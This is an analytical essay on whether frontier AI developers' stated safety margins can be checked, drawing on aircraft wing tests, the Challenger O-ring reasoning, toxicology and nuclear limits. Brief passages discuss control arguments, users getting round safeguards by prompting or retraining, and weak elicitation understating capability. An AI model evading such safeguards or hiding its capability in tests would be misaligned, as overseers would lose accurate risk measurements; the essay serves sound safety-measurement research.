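# Required and realized safety factors for frontier AI: can developers' stated safety margins be checked against measured capability?

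## What a safety factor is, and what would correspond to it for an AI model

A safety factor, or factor of safety, measures how far a structure's strength exceeds the load on it. Engineers use the term for two quantities. The realized safety factor is the load at which a particular structure would fail, as determined by calculation or test, divided by the load it actually carries. The required safety factor, also called the design factor, is the number that a law, standard, contract or custom requires. A footbridge that would fail at three times its heaviest load has a realized factor of 3, which meets a required factor of 2 but not one of 4.

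Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now write about buffers, alert thresholds and safety margins that should separate what a model can do from what would be dangerous. European rules now ask for such a margin. An engineer who claims a safety factor of 3 for a bridge can provide the two numbers behind it, and an inspector can compare their ratio with the one the design code requires. For an AI model, it is less clear what the two numbers would be, who has them, and whether their ratio would mean anything.

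### Two factors and two margins

A weight on a wire rope is about the simplest structure there is. Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, an engineer's blog post on how the profession uses the term, takes a common rope one inch in diameter, with a strength of 103,400 pounds, and hangs 20,000 pounds from it:

realized factor = strength ÷ load = 103,400 ÷ 20,000 = 5.17

Both figures are in pounds, so their ratio has no units. A code can therefore state one required factor, whatever units the designer works in.

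A rope has basically one way to fail, but a horizontal beam can bend permanently, roll over sideways, buckle locally where a part is long and thin, or tear at its bolts and welds. Each of these failures has its own safety factor, and a generous factor against bending doesn't help if the bolts shear.

"Margin of safety" is a related term with two conventions behind it. Many textbooks use it for spare capacity, which is the realized factor minus one. The rope has a spare capacity of 4.17, so it could take 4.17 further loads of the same size before breaking. NASA uses the term for a check against the requirement. The formula in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) is

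margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × required factor) − 1

where the limit load is the largest load that the structure may meet in service. This is the same as dividing the realized factor by the required factor and subtracting one. Suppose a rule demanded a factor of 5 for the rope. Its margin would then be 103,400 ÷ 100,000 − 1, or about 0.03, which is a pass, though only just. One rope thus has a margin of 4.17 or 0.03 depending on the convention. For checking a promise the NASA form is the more useful, because zero is the pass mark whatever the required factor happens to be.

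These two sources even use "factor of safety" differently. Dr. Drang calculates it as a ratio for a given rope, while NASA's is a multiplier that the designer must apply to the expected load, so it is a required factor.

If an engineer knew both the strength and the load exactly, a safety factor barely above 1 would be enough. *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, lists five things the extra strength covers: higher loads than anyone foresaw, worse material, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in the design or calculations. It classes the first two as variability and the other three as uncertainty. The less engineers know, the larger the required factor tends to be. NASA requires at least 1.4 against rupture for metal structures. For unpressurized glass in robotic spacecraft, it requires 3.0 if the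 project tests the part and 5.0 if the project relies on analysis alone. One of NASA's preconditions is that the service environment and limit loads "shall be well defined", so the factors are not meant to compensate for a completely unknown load. They also assume materials whose properties engineers have already characterized well.

### Capability as load, danger as strength

For an AI model, the natural counterpart to load is measured capability, because it rises as developers train better models. The counterpart to strength is the danger threshold, the level of capability at which whoever sets the threshold judges that serious harm becomes possible without stronger safeguards. The required safety factor then determines a lower level, the alert threshold, at which the developer has said it will act.

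- realized factor = danger threshold ÷ measured capability
- alert threshold = danger threshold ÷ required factor
- margin of safety = realized factor ÷ required factor − 1

The last line can be rewritten as alert threshold ÷ measured capability − 1. The margin is positive exactly when the model is below the alert threshold, which is why a promise to act at an alert threshold looks much like a promise to keep a safety factor.

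Developers put their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organization METR, lists twelve companies with such a policy and finds capability thresholds in nine of those policies. The measurements usually appear in the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safety decisions. Anyone computing a margin therefore needs both documents.

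The measurement depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Weak elicitation acts like a scale that reads low, making the load look smaller than it is and the safety factor look larger. OpenAI's framework, which METR's survey quotes, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Experiments have since measured how much such tests can miss.

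The strength side is harder to measure. A manufacturer can list a rope's breaking strength because ropes of that kind have broken in tests, but nobody can test the world to failure against a capable model. The world's strength depends on who the attackers are, what they already know, and how good the defences are, so a danger threshold can move even if the model stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes capability thresholds for using capability as a proxy for risk and often neglecting outside factors such as the threat landscape.

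Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct kind of limit, called a risk threshold. One example might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit could help place the danger threshold, but someone would still have to estimate the likelihood.

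The Carnegie Endowment (2024) has suggested testing models closer to the breaking point with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could run in principle. In one, a model might walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Most tests are far easier. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but when it passes, the tester learns little about how far the model is from being dangerous, only that the test is now too easy for it.

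Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a deeper objection to the whole comparison in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They point out that a failed bridge may kill people but will not kill a billion, and that its builders can reasonably estimate the best and worst outcomes. They argue that such estimates often can't be made for frontier AI. I take this as an argument about how large the required factor should be and how much to trust a calculated one.

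### A worked example

Testers measure a hypothetical model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If the danger threshold is 40 hours and the required safety factor is 4, the alert threshold is 40 ÷ 4, or 10 hours. The testers estimate the model's time horizon at 2.5 hours, with an upper bound of 5 hours.

The realized factor is 40 ÷ 2.5, or 16, on the best estimate. At the less favourable upper bound it is 8, twice the required factor of 4, which gives a margin of safety of 8 ÷ 4 − 1, or 1.

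The danger threshold, assumed above to be 40 hours, may be uncertain. Experts might agree only that it lies between 10 and 40 hours, because a model that can handle 10-hour tasks may already be enough for a patient attacker who does the rest by hand.

| Danger threshold | Capability figure | Realized factor | Margin of safety (required factor 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.5 hours (estimate) | 16 | 3 |
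| 40 hours | 5 hours (upper bound) | 8 | 1 |
| 20 hours | 5 hours (upper bound) | 4 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 2.5 hours (estimate) | 4 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 5 hours (upper bound) | 2 | −0.5 |

In the worst case, danger starts at 10 hours, so the factor is 2 and the model fails, although the model hasn't changed and, at 5 hours, is still well under the 10-hour alert threshold. The alert would sound only once the model had reached the danger threshold. Staying below an alert threshold proves that a model meets the required factor only if we know where the danger threshold lies. Here, the proof holds if danger starts at 20 hours or later. For it to hold across the whole range, a developer would have to set the alert at 2.5 hours, which this model might already have passed.

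Structural engineers now tend to separate the two kinds of doubt by splitting the safety factor into a load factor and a resistance factor, as Dr. Drang explains. They typically multiply the changeable load on an office floor by 1.6 and the calculated bending strength of a steel beam by 0.90, because they are less sure of the load than of the steel. In the AI example, doubt about the measurement divides the safety factor by 2 and doubt about the danger threshold divides it by 4, which reduces it from 16 to 2. The larger doubt is about the threshold, which corresponds to the beam's strength, whereas in buildings the load is usually less certain.

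### Scales that allow division

The example works because hours have a true zero: zero hours means no time at all, so 40 hours is four times 10 hours in any unit of time. The Celsius scale doesn't start from a true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which does, the difference is under 4%.

A benchmark score of zero means that a model got none of that benchmark's questions right, not that it has no ability. The ratio between two models' scores therefore depends on which questions are included. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80. If we add 100 easy questions that both get right, the scores become 70% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.3. If we instead remove 30 of the original 100 that both got right, the scores become 14% and 71%, a ratio of 5. The models haven't changed, so 80% cannot mean twice the ability of 40%.

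Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excludes Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, from its list of useful indicators because scores on it have reached about 93%. Even a much stronger model could raise that score by a factor of only about 1.08.

The same caution applies to risk scores. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organization's threshold of 0.25. Dividing the threshold by the score gives 1.39. This ratio is meaningful if the scores are probabilities of a defined harm, but it means very little if they are weighted points from a checklist. In either case, the organization requires no margin below the threshold, since any score under 0.25 passes.

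A safety factor based on time horizons in hours requires the danger threshold and the measurement to refer to the same kind of task and the same success rate. Even then, a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Training computation also has a true zero, so it can be compared as a ratio. Anthropic stated its first buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. But this ratio compares inputs, and their relation to dangerous ability has yet to be shown.

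### Earlier attempts to use the idea

Few authors appear to have applied the engineering safety factor to AI, and those who have mean different things by it. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, calls the ratio of failure load to design load a safety factor and the difference between them a safety margin. He is concerned with prediction error in uses such as medical diagnosis and loan approval. He takes the ratio of a model's expected loss to the lowest loss attainable by someone who knew the true conditions, and looks for a model that keeps this ratio small in the worst conditions. He also treats a fairness rule as a safety factor, where the ratio of risks between protected and unprotected groups has a required value such as 4/5. Both ratios have stated formulas, but they concern a model's mistakes rather than dangerous capabilities, which are things a model does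 well.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, come closest to the translation above. They suggest that developers demonstrate an acceptable margin of safety between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and track that margin through component tasks or proxy tasks of varying difficulty. They cite factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures, and note that where a large margin is impractical, industries compensate with more frequent inspections and tighter process controls. They treat "margin of safety" and "safety factor" as synonyms and give no scale or required value for AI.

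Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer something like a number. For models whose weights anyone will be able to download, they suggest staying well below human expert level, for example with a threshold "halfway to human expert levels". The safety factor this implies depends on the scale used to measure capability. If expert level were 40-hour tasks, halfway would be 20 hours on a linear scale, a factor of 2, but about 6.3 hours on a logarithmic scale that starts at one hour, a factor of more than 6.

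Raman and colleagues suggest, as one option, checking that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues use the lower end in their proposed trigger for cyber risk. A model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text it processes. It needs stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on its rate of complete attacks exceeds zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, which gives an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.56. With this type of interval, a single success is enough to raise the lower bound above zero and trigger the requirement for stronger safeguards.

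A model with no successes poses a more serious problem, because by the same method 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 31%. A lower bound on that rate can show that a capability is present, but showing that a safety factor is intact requires the upper bound and usually many more runs.

### Safeguards as a second quantity

A bridge too weak for lorries can stay open if a guard turns them away, but the guard doesn't strengthen the bridge, and his reliability has to be measured separately. Similarly, safeguards on AI models, such as refusals, usage monitoring and protection of the model's weights, limit the harm from a capable model and need their own required and measured levels.

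The distinction also appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument", in which the system is acceptable because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. That argument needs a margin in capability. Once a model is too capable for it, a developer can turn to a control argument, which holds that safeguards prevent the harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They want frameworks to require that if an indicator of risk reaches its threshold, an indicator of the safeguards' effectiveness must reach a threshold too. They also want safety margins in the thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

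The two quantities should be kept separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as capability minus control, but warns that the subtraction needs a common scale, which does not yet exist. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. There is also a practical reason to keep them apart. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether, because users can get round them with clever prompts or remove them with further training.

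Anterola and colleagues show what a required factor for safeguards might look like. They estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then scale the result by the model's exposure relative to open public access. To keep the added harm under a benchmark of $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, a reduction by a factor of about 67. They call this figure illustrative, and it depends on their own assumptions and on an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime. They quote a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for that estimate, which would put the required factor between about 13 and about 130.

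Estimating the realized factor would require records of how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users evade monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks, and how secure its weights are. An outsider would need audit access to see these records. Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing set of safeguards achieves the reduction.

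## An aircraft wing and a rocket seal: a factor that was tested and one that was not

An outsider can compare the required and realized safety factors of an airliner's wing using published figures. The required factor is set by law. The realized factor comes from a test in which the manufacturer bends a full-size airframe until it breaks or reaches the required load, and newspapers often report the result. NASA officials also claimed a safety factor for the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They too based it on measurements, but their ratio didn't describe any real margin.

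### The 1.5 rule

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a safety factor of 1.5 for large transport aircraft, as do the European rules, which begin with *CS 25.301 Loads* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The limit load is the largest load the aircraft is expected to meet in service, and the ultimate load is 1.5 times that. Up to limit load, the structure must not suffer any harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may deform permanently, but it must hold for at least three seconds.

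Limit load is already well above the load in everyday flying. The Columbian, carrying a Seattle Times report, said that ultimate load in a recent Boeing test represented a manoeuvre at 3.75 times the force of gravity (3.75 G). That puts limit load at 2.5 G, while normal flight reaches at most 1.3 G. Ultimate load is therefore nearly 3 times the highest load in normal flight. A manufacturer could honestly quote that figure as a safety factor, but the factor in the law is relative to limit load.

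Manufacturers must also show that they have calculated the loads correctly. EASA expects them to measure loads in flight, for example with strain gauges, unless their methods have already proved reliable. These flights generally don't need to go beyond about 80% of limit load, and manufacturers can rely on calculation above that. If the calculated loads are too low, EASA wants the manufacturer to find the faulty part of the analysis, not just multiply all the results by a correction factor.

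Nobody derived the figure 1.5 from theory. *Factor of Safety*, a US Air Force history by Muller and Schmid (1978), quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s, American engineers assumed a factor of about 2, but they had no agreed load to apply it to. They designed each type of aircraft to survive a certain acceleration and expected pilots to normally stay at or below half of that. In 1924, James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an Army test and recorded 7.8 G in an aeroplane with a design load of 8.5 G. On that flight the factor was 8.5 ÷ 7.8, or about 1.09. Muller and Schmid conclude that the supposed factor of 2 was more of an opinion, based on limited data about how pilots usually flew.

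The US Army Air Corps introduced a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, write that the factor, like the rules of baseball, grew out of experience and has no single source. Aircraft with roughly that factor were flying safely. Some metals of the period also broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which they began to deform permanently. This supported the choice but, according to Muller and Schmid, did not determine it. In 1936 an Air Corps engineer proposed the terms "limit" and "ultimate" to clear up confusion about which load people meant.

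The required factor is therefore a convention, but that doesn't make it harder to audit. An auditor needs a number that everyone uses, even if it isn't the best one.

The factor also covers only some of the things that can go wrong. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit, bending beyond what the limit load would cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, statistical variation in materials, or manufacturing faults. Hansson, by contrast, includes worse material and human error among the things safety factors are for. Aircraft designers can manage with 1.5 partly because they deal with such doubts separately. For example, if a company relies on tests alone for a metal part whose failure no other part could make up for, EASA has it raise the test loads, typically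 by 15%, because the tested part might be stronger than others of its kind.

Aircraft sometimes need the extra strength. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in a gust that the accident report judged to be considerably above the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet and survived forces of up to 5 G.

### The A380 wing breaks early

In February 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse tested the wings of an A380 airliner. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that the wings had already passed the test at limit load. The engineers then raised the load towards 1.5 times the limit. When the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their normal position, both wings cracked between the engines at the same moment.

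Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said that this happened between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, according to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006), a round-up of the press coverage. A later report, FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*, gives the figure as 1.45. With that figure,

margin of safety = 1.45 ÷ 1.5 − 1 = −0.033

so the wing was about 3% too weak.

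Garcia also said that Airbus's calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load". The company had been trying to save weight, and strength beyond the requirement adds weight that the aircraft carries on every flight. The engineers had thus aimed for a realized factor of almost exactly 1.5, so an error of 3% in the wrong direction was enough to fail the test. AIN presents the same 3% as a sign of how accurate the calculations were, and predicting the breaking point of such a large structure that closely is impressive.

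Airbus told AIN that the measurements, and how well they matched the predictions, showed that the wing had the required performance. Garcia expected "essentially no modifications", but Airbus later strengthened the wing slightly. Raising the safety factor from 1.45 to 1.5 required making the weak area about 3.4% stronger. Engineers added strips to some of the stringers, the long stiffeners along the inside of a wing's skin. The strips and their bolts weighed 30 kg, according to a Flight International report reposted in a forum thread, *A380 modification because of the test results*. Max Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that Airbus installed the strips on the first aircraft for Singapore Airlines and planned to add them to wings it had already delivered. In later wings, it would build the extra strength into the parts.

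Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, insisted that the wing test "will not be redone", Flight International reported. Under EASA's guidance, a company whose structure fails below ultimate load should investigate the cause. Whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the broken specimen can validate the analysis. Kingsley-Jones reported that EASA had reviewed Airbus's findings and approved its approach, but had not yet approved the strips. Airbus never had to repeat the destructive test. The A380 nevertheless holds a certificate to the same standard as other transport aircraft, as a contributor to a system-safety mailing list pointed out in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*.

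The certified A380 therefore has a calculated safety factor of at least 1.5, which relies on a test in which the wing broke at about 1.45. This seems reasonable to me because the gap was small and the engineers knew where the wing had failed. It would be much harder to defend if the wing had broken at 1.1. However, although the public could see the requirement and the failure, it had to trust EASA's reading of Airbus's analysis for the last 3%.

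### Other wings, and what made the comparison possible

Boeing tested the wings of its 777 on 14 January 1995. According to Aviation Week, engineers bent them by about 25 feet over two and a half hours, until they snapped at the point the company had forecast. They broke at 154% of the maximum expected load, according to the caption to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. That was enough to pass, but relative to the maximum load expected for each aircraft, the 777's wings were only about 6% stronger than the A380's.

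The Columbian reported that Boeing stopped its wing test of the later 787 at a factor of 1.5 and lowered the wings without breaking them. Broken composite wings can release unhealthy fibres into the air. A test that stops at 1.5 shows that the aircraft meets the requirement, but not by how much it exceeds it.

In September 2019 Boeing tested the 777X, a new version of the 777. At 1.48 times limit load, the skin on the underside of the fuselage just behind the wing buckled and tore open. The wings did not break. The Columbian reported that regulators would probably accept analysis and local reinforcement instead of a second test, as they had for the A380.

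| Aircraft | Highest load reached ÷ limit load | Margin of safety (required factor 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 (1995) | 1.54, broke | 0.027 |
| Boeing 787 | 1.5, did not break | at least 0 |
| Boeing 777X (2019) | 1.48, broke | −0.013 |
| Airbus A380 (2006) | 1.45, broke | −0.033 |

Anyone can check the last column with a calculator, but only because companies and regulators had already agreed how to determine the limit load and because nobody could dispute this kind of failure. The agreement meant that 1.45 was a multiple of a definite load. When the 777X tore open, workers in the next bay heard it, and one said that the ground shook.

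The required factor was also decades old. If Airbus had been free to choose its own factor after the test, it could have chosen 1.4, citing NASA's acceptance of that factor for metal structures on spacecraft, and the A380 would have passed.

Finally, regulators could see what happened for themselves. Six US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials watched the 777X test from the control room, and two EASA representatives observed the wing test of the A400M, a military transport, as FlightGlobal reported. These agencies could also withhold the certificate an airliner needs to carry passengers.

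### "A safety factor of three"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known of trouble with these joints for years. In 1977, two of its engineers urged a redesign after early tests in which pressure opened a gap in the seals, the opposite of what the manufacturer had assumed. On several later flights, hot gas eroded the rings.

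The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, looks at how officials had convinced themselves that it was safe to keep flying. Part of their reasoning went like this:

1. On an earlier flight, 51-C, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius.
2. In an experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it failed only when the cut was a full radius deep.
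3. A full radius is three times one-third of a radius, so there was "a safety factor of three".

Both measurements were real, and the division is correct. The result even looks like a realized safety factor.

Feynman replied with the example of a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load without any beam cracking, permanently deforming or breaking. If the expected load cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. In Feynman's words, "There was no safety factor at all". The O-rings, likewise, were not supposed to erode. Their erosion was a sign that the engineers had misunderstood something, but officials were using it as evidence of safety.

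The aircraft rules make the same distinction. A wing that suffers harmful permanent damage at limit load has failed, even if it would not break until much later. If the permitted depth of erosion is zero, the factor for the O-ring is 0 ÷ ⅓, or 0.

Even if we accept some erosion, one-third of a radius is the wrong number to divide by, because limit load is a maximum and the one-third figure came from a single flight. The erosion varied between flights and between joints, and nobody understood why. NASA could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next launch.

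Officials did have a mathematical model. It treated the gas as a jet hitting the ring and calculated the heat where the jet came to a stop, a step Feynman thought reasonable. The modellers then used data on a similar material to estimate erosion from heat, assuming that erosion grew as heat to the power of 0.58 because that exponent fitted best. After adjusting some other numbers, they got the model to agree with the observed erosion of one-third of a radius. But some of the original data points were a factor of two above or below the fitted curve. For that reason alone, the true erosion might well be twice the prediction, or two-thirds of a radius, which would reduce the factor of 3 to 1.5. Other parts of the model were also uncertain, such as the strength of the jet, which depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint.

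The formula also shows how much the claimed safety factor depends on the quantity used to measure it. For the erosion to triple, the heat would have to rise by a factor of 3^(1/0.58), or about 6.6. An official could therefore have claimed a safety factor of 3 based on erosion depth or about 6.6 based on heat for the same ring.

The numerator also has a problem, because the full radius was not really the seal's failure point. Cutting a ring shows how deep a cut it can survive, but a seal fails when it lets gas through. On some flights gas had already blown past the rings. Feynman took this as evidence that a ring might fail when the gas had eroded only part of it, or none at all. The depth of erosion therefore didn't determine whether the seal would hold.

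The remaining argument was that earlier flights with eroded rings had come back safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

### Cracked turbine blades

Engineers sometimes keep using parts they know may crack, and this can be sensible. Feynman discusses such a case in the shuttle's main engines, where the dispute was over what should count as a failure.

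NASA originally adopted an FAA practice with a required factor of 2. Before certifying an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two sample engines for twice that time without a failure. The true factor is larger than 2 because the FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, although a cracked blade can usually run for some time before it breaks.

NASA later applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. In the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of 2 would have put the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. When people objected that the factor was gone, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 was cautious. Feynman points out that two other turbines that had run at least as long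 had 17 cracked blades between them.

The cracks may also have formed before 1,375 seconds, which is when inspectors found them. Inspectors had last seen the blades intact at 1,100 seconds, and some later experiments produced cracks as early as 1,150.

Finally, some argued that a cracked blade should not count as a failure unless it broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

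| What counts as the failure point | Seconds at full power | Factor at a limit of 1,375 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest cracks in later experiments | 1,150 | 0.84 |
| Earliest cracks when NASA set the limit | 1,375 | 1.0 |
| Cracked blades that had not yet broken | about 3,000 | at least 2.2 |
| The one turbine without cracks | 3,800 | at least 2.8 |

The required factor was 2, so the blades pass or fail depending on the row.

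Feynman admits that the last definition might have been acceptable. If cracks always grow slowly, engineers can inspect the blades between flights and replace the cracked ones, so cracking becomes a maintenance problem. The FAA was considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow, but only with careful analysis, thoroughly tested materials and conditions within known experience. The shuttle engine had none of these. NASA had relaxed its definition after the cracks appeared, without knowing enough about how fast they would grow.

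### Questions to ask of any claimed margin

The same questions apply to a wing, a seal or an AI model:

- What is the load, and is it an agreed maximum or just the highest value that someone has seen so far?
- What counts as failure? Could the system fail in some other way while the measured quantity still looks fine?
- Did someone fix the required factor and the definition of failure before seeing the results?
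- Has anything already happened that the design was supposed to rule out?
- Did the testers reach the failure point, stop short of it, or calculate it? If they calculated it, what test supports the calculation?
- How large is the likely error compared with the margin? For the A380, an error of 3% was enough to use up a margin of zero.
- Which outsiders saw the test and the analysis, and could they have stopped the product from going into use?

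## Nuclear plants and chemical exposure: required margins when the failure point is uncertain

Airbus could measure the strength of a wing by breaking one. Regulators of pesticides and nuclear plants also require safety margins, but no one is allowed to dose people with a pesticide until they fall ill, or drain a working reactor to see when the fuel fails. The regulators therefore use a substitute for the failure point. The danger threshold for an AI model poses much the same problem.

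### Doses without observed harm

Toxicologists usually start with animals. They give groups of rats or mice different daily doses and note the highest dose at which they see no harm. This dose takes the place of a structure's strength, and the dose people actually receive is the load:

margin of exposure = highest dose without observed harm ÷ actual exposure

The margin of exposure is a realized factor. Assessors calculate the required factor by multiplying "uncertainty factors", one for each source of uncertainty. They commonly use 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the test animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The margin of exposure must then be at least 10 × 10, or 100.

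The European Food Safety Authority applied this benchmark in its 2013 assessment of the sweetener aspartame. The highest dose without observed harm in rats was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram. The authority's high estimate of intake for young children who consume a lot of aspartame was about 36 milligrams per kilogram per day.

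- margin of exposure = 4,000 ÷ 36 = 111
- margin of safety = 111 ÷ 100 − 1 = 0.11

A factor of 111 exceeds the required 100 by only 11%, though it is far larger than the 1.5 for aircraft. Most of it covers the two uncertainties about sensitivity.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the highest dose divided by the uncertainty factors a reference dose, which corresponds to the alert threshold for an AI model. In a background paper on the method, EPA explains that a working group replaced "safety factor" with "uncertainty factor" and "margin of safety" with "margin of exposure" because it wanted "less value-laden terminology". The change makes sense because a ratio of 50 between two doses may or may not be safe, depending on the benchmark.

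The numerator, the highest tested dose at which no harm was seen, is an imprecise estimate of where harm begins. If researchers test doses of 10, 100 and 1,000 and see harm only at 1,000, they record 100, although harm might begin at 110 or at 900. Seeing no harm in 10 animals is also compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 31%, compared with about 7% for 50 animals. Researchers using a small group can therefore easily miss an effect that a larger study would find, and record a higher "safe" dose. An AI model that fails a hacking test 10 times out of 10 could likewise have a true success rate of up to 31%, and poor elicitation inflates its margin further by missing some of its capability.

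Outsiders can challenge each uncertainty factor separately because each has its own stated reason. US law adds another factor of 10 to protect infants and children, which EPA may change if it has reliable data. An order in the Federal Register (2012) addresses an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that EPA had unlawfully reduced this factor for the insecticide dichlorvos. A margin of exposure of 300 would fail against the benchmark of 1,000 that applies with all three factors of 10, but would pass if the children's factor were removed, because the benchmark would drop to 100.

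EPA can also act when an exposure exceeds the level it considers safe. In August 2024, EPA (2024) used an emergency power for the first time in almost 40 years to suspend the weedkiller DCPA, which threatened the brain development of unborn children. The agency estimated that some pregnant workers handling DCPA could receive four to 20 times the dose it considered safe for the fetus, a margin of safety between −0.75 and −0.95. It also said treated fields could stay unsafe for 25 days or more. The manufacturer, AMVAC, had proposed precautions, but EPA found no practicable combination that would be enough. AMVAC then said it would cancel its remaining US DCPA products.

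### The 2,200-degree limit

In most US power reactors, uranium pellets sit inside thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up, reacts with steam and can turn brittle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* therefore requires an emergency cooling system that keeps the calculated cladding temperature at or below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). The operator must calculate this temperature for breaks of many sizes and locations, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Among other limits for these accidents, oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.

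The rule contains no required ratio. If a plant calculates a peak of 2,110°F, the useful figure is the 90-degree difference between that peak and the 2,200°F limit. Dividing one temperature by the other would be a mistake, because Fahrenheit has no true zero. Whether 90 degrees is a large margin depends on how far off the calculation might be.

Operators can deal with this in two ways. They can use a model with features that the regulations prescribe, or they can use a realistic model, compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. The regulation doesn't specify a percentage, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has accepted 95% probability, and operators commonly show it with 95% confidence.

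One common way to do so needs surprisingly little computing:

1. Engineers list the uncertain inputs, such as the heat still coming from the fuel, and give each a range of values with probabilities.
2. They draw a value for each input at random and calculate the peak temperature.
3. They repeat this 59 times and take the highest result.

T is the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 95% chance of being below T, so the chance that all 59 are is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The highest of the 59 is therefore at or above T with just over 95% confidence. If that result is under 2,200°F, the operator has shown with the same confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below 2,200°F. With 58 runs, the chance that all are below T would be 5.1%, slightly over the 5% limit.

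The operator has to choose the number of runs beforehand. It may plan 93 runs and use the second-highest result, which gives the same confidence. But if it does 59 runs, gets 2,230°F, and then draws new sets until one passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a model fails all 59 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate on that task is below 5% with 95% confidence, provided the test conditions bring out its full ability.

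Operators must also keep the calculation up to date. If they find errors or make changes that shift the peak temperature by more than 50°F, they must report this to the NRC within 30 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, so an error of +30°F and another of −30°F count as 60°F. This is a good rule, because two large mistakes that offset each other are still a reason to doubt the model.

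None of this shows whether 2,200°F is the right limit, because the 95% covers uncertainty in the calculated temperature (the load) but not uncertainty about how hot the fuel can get before it becomes dangerous.

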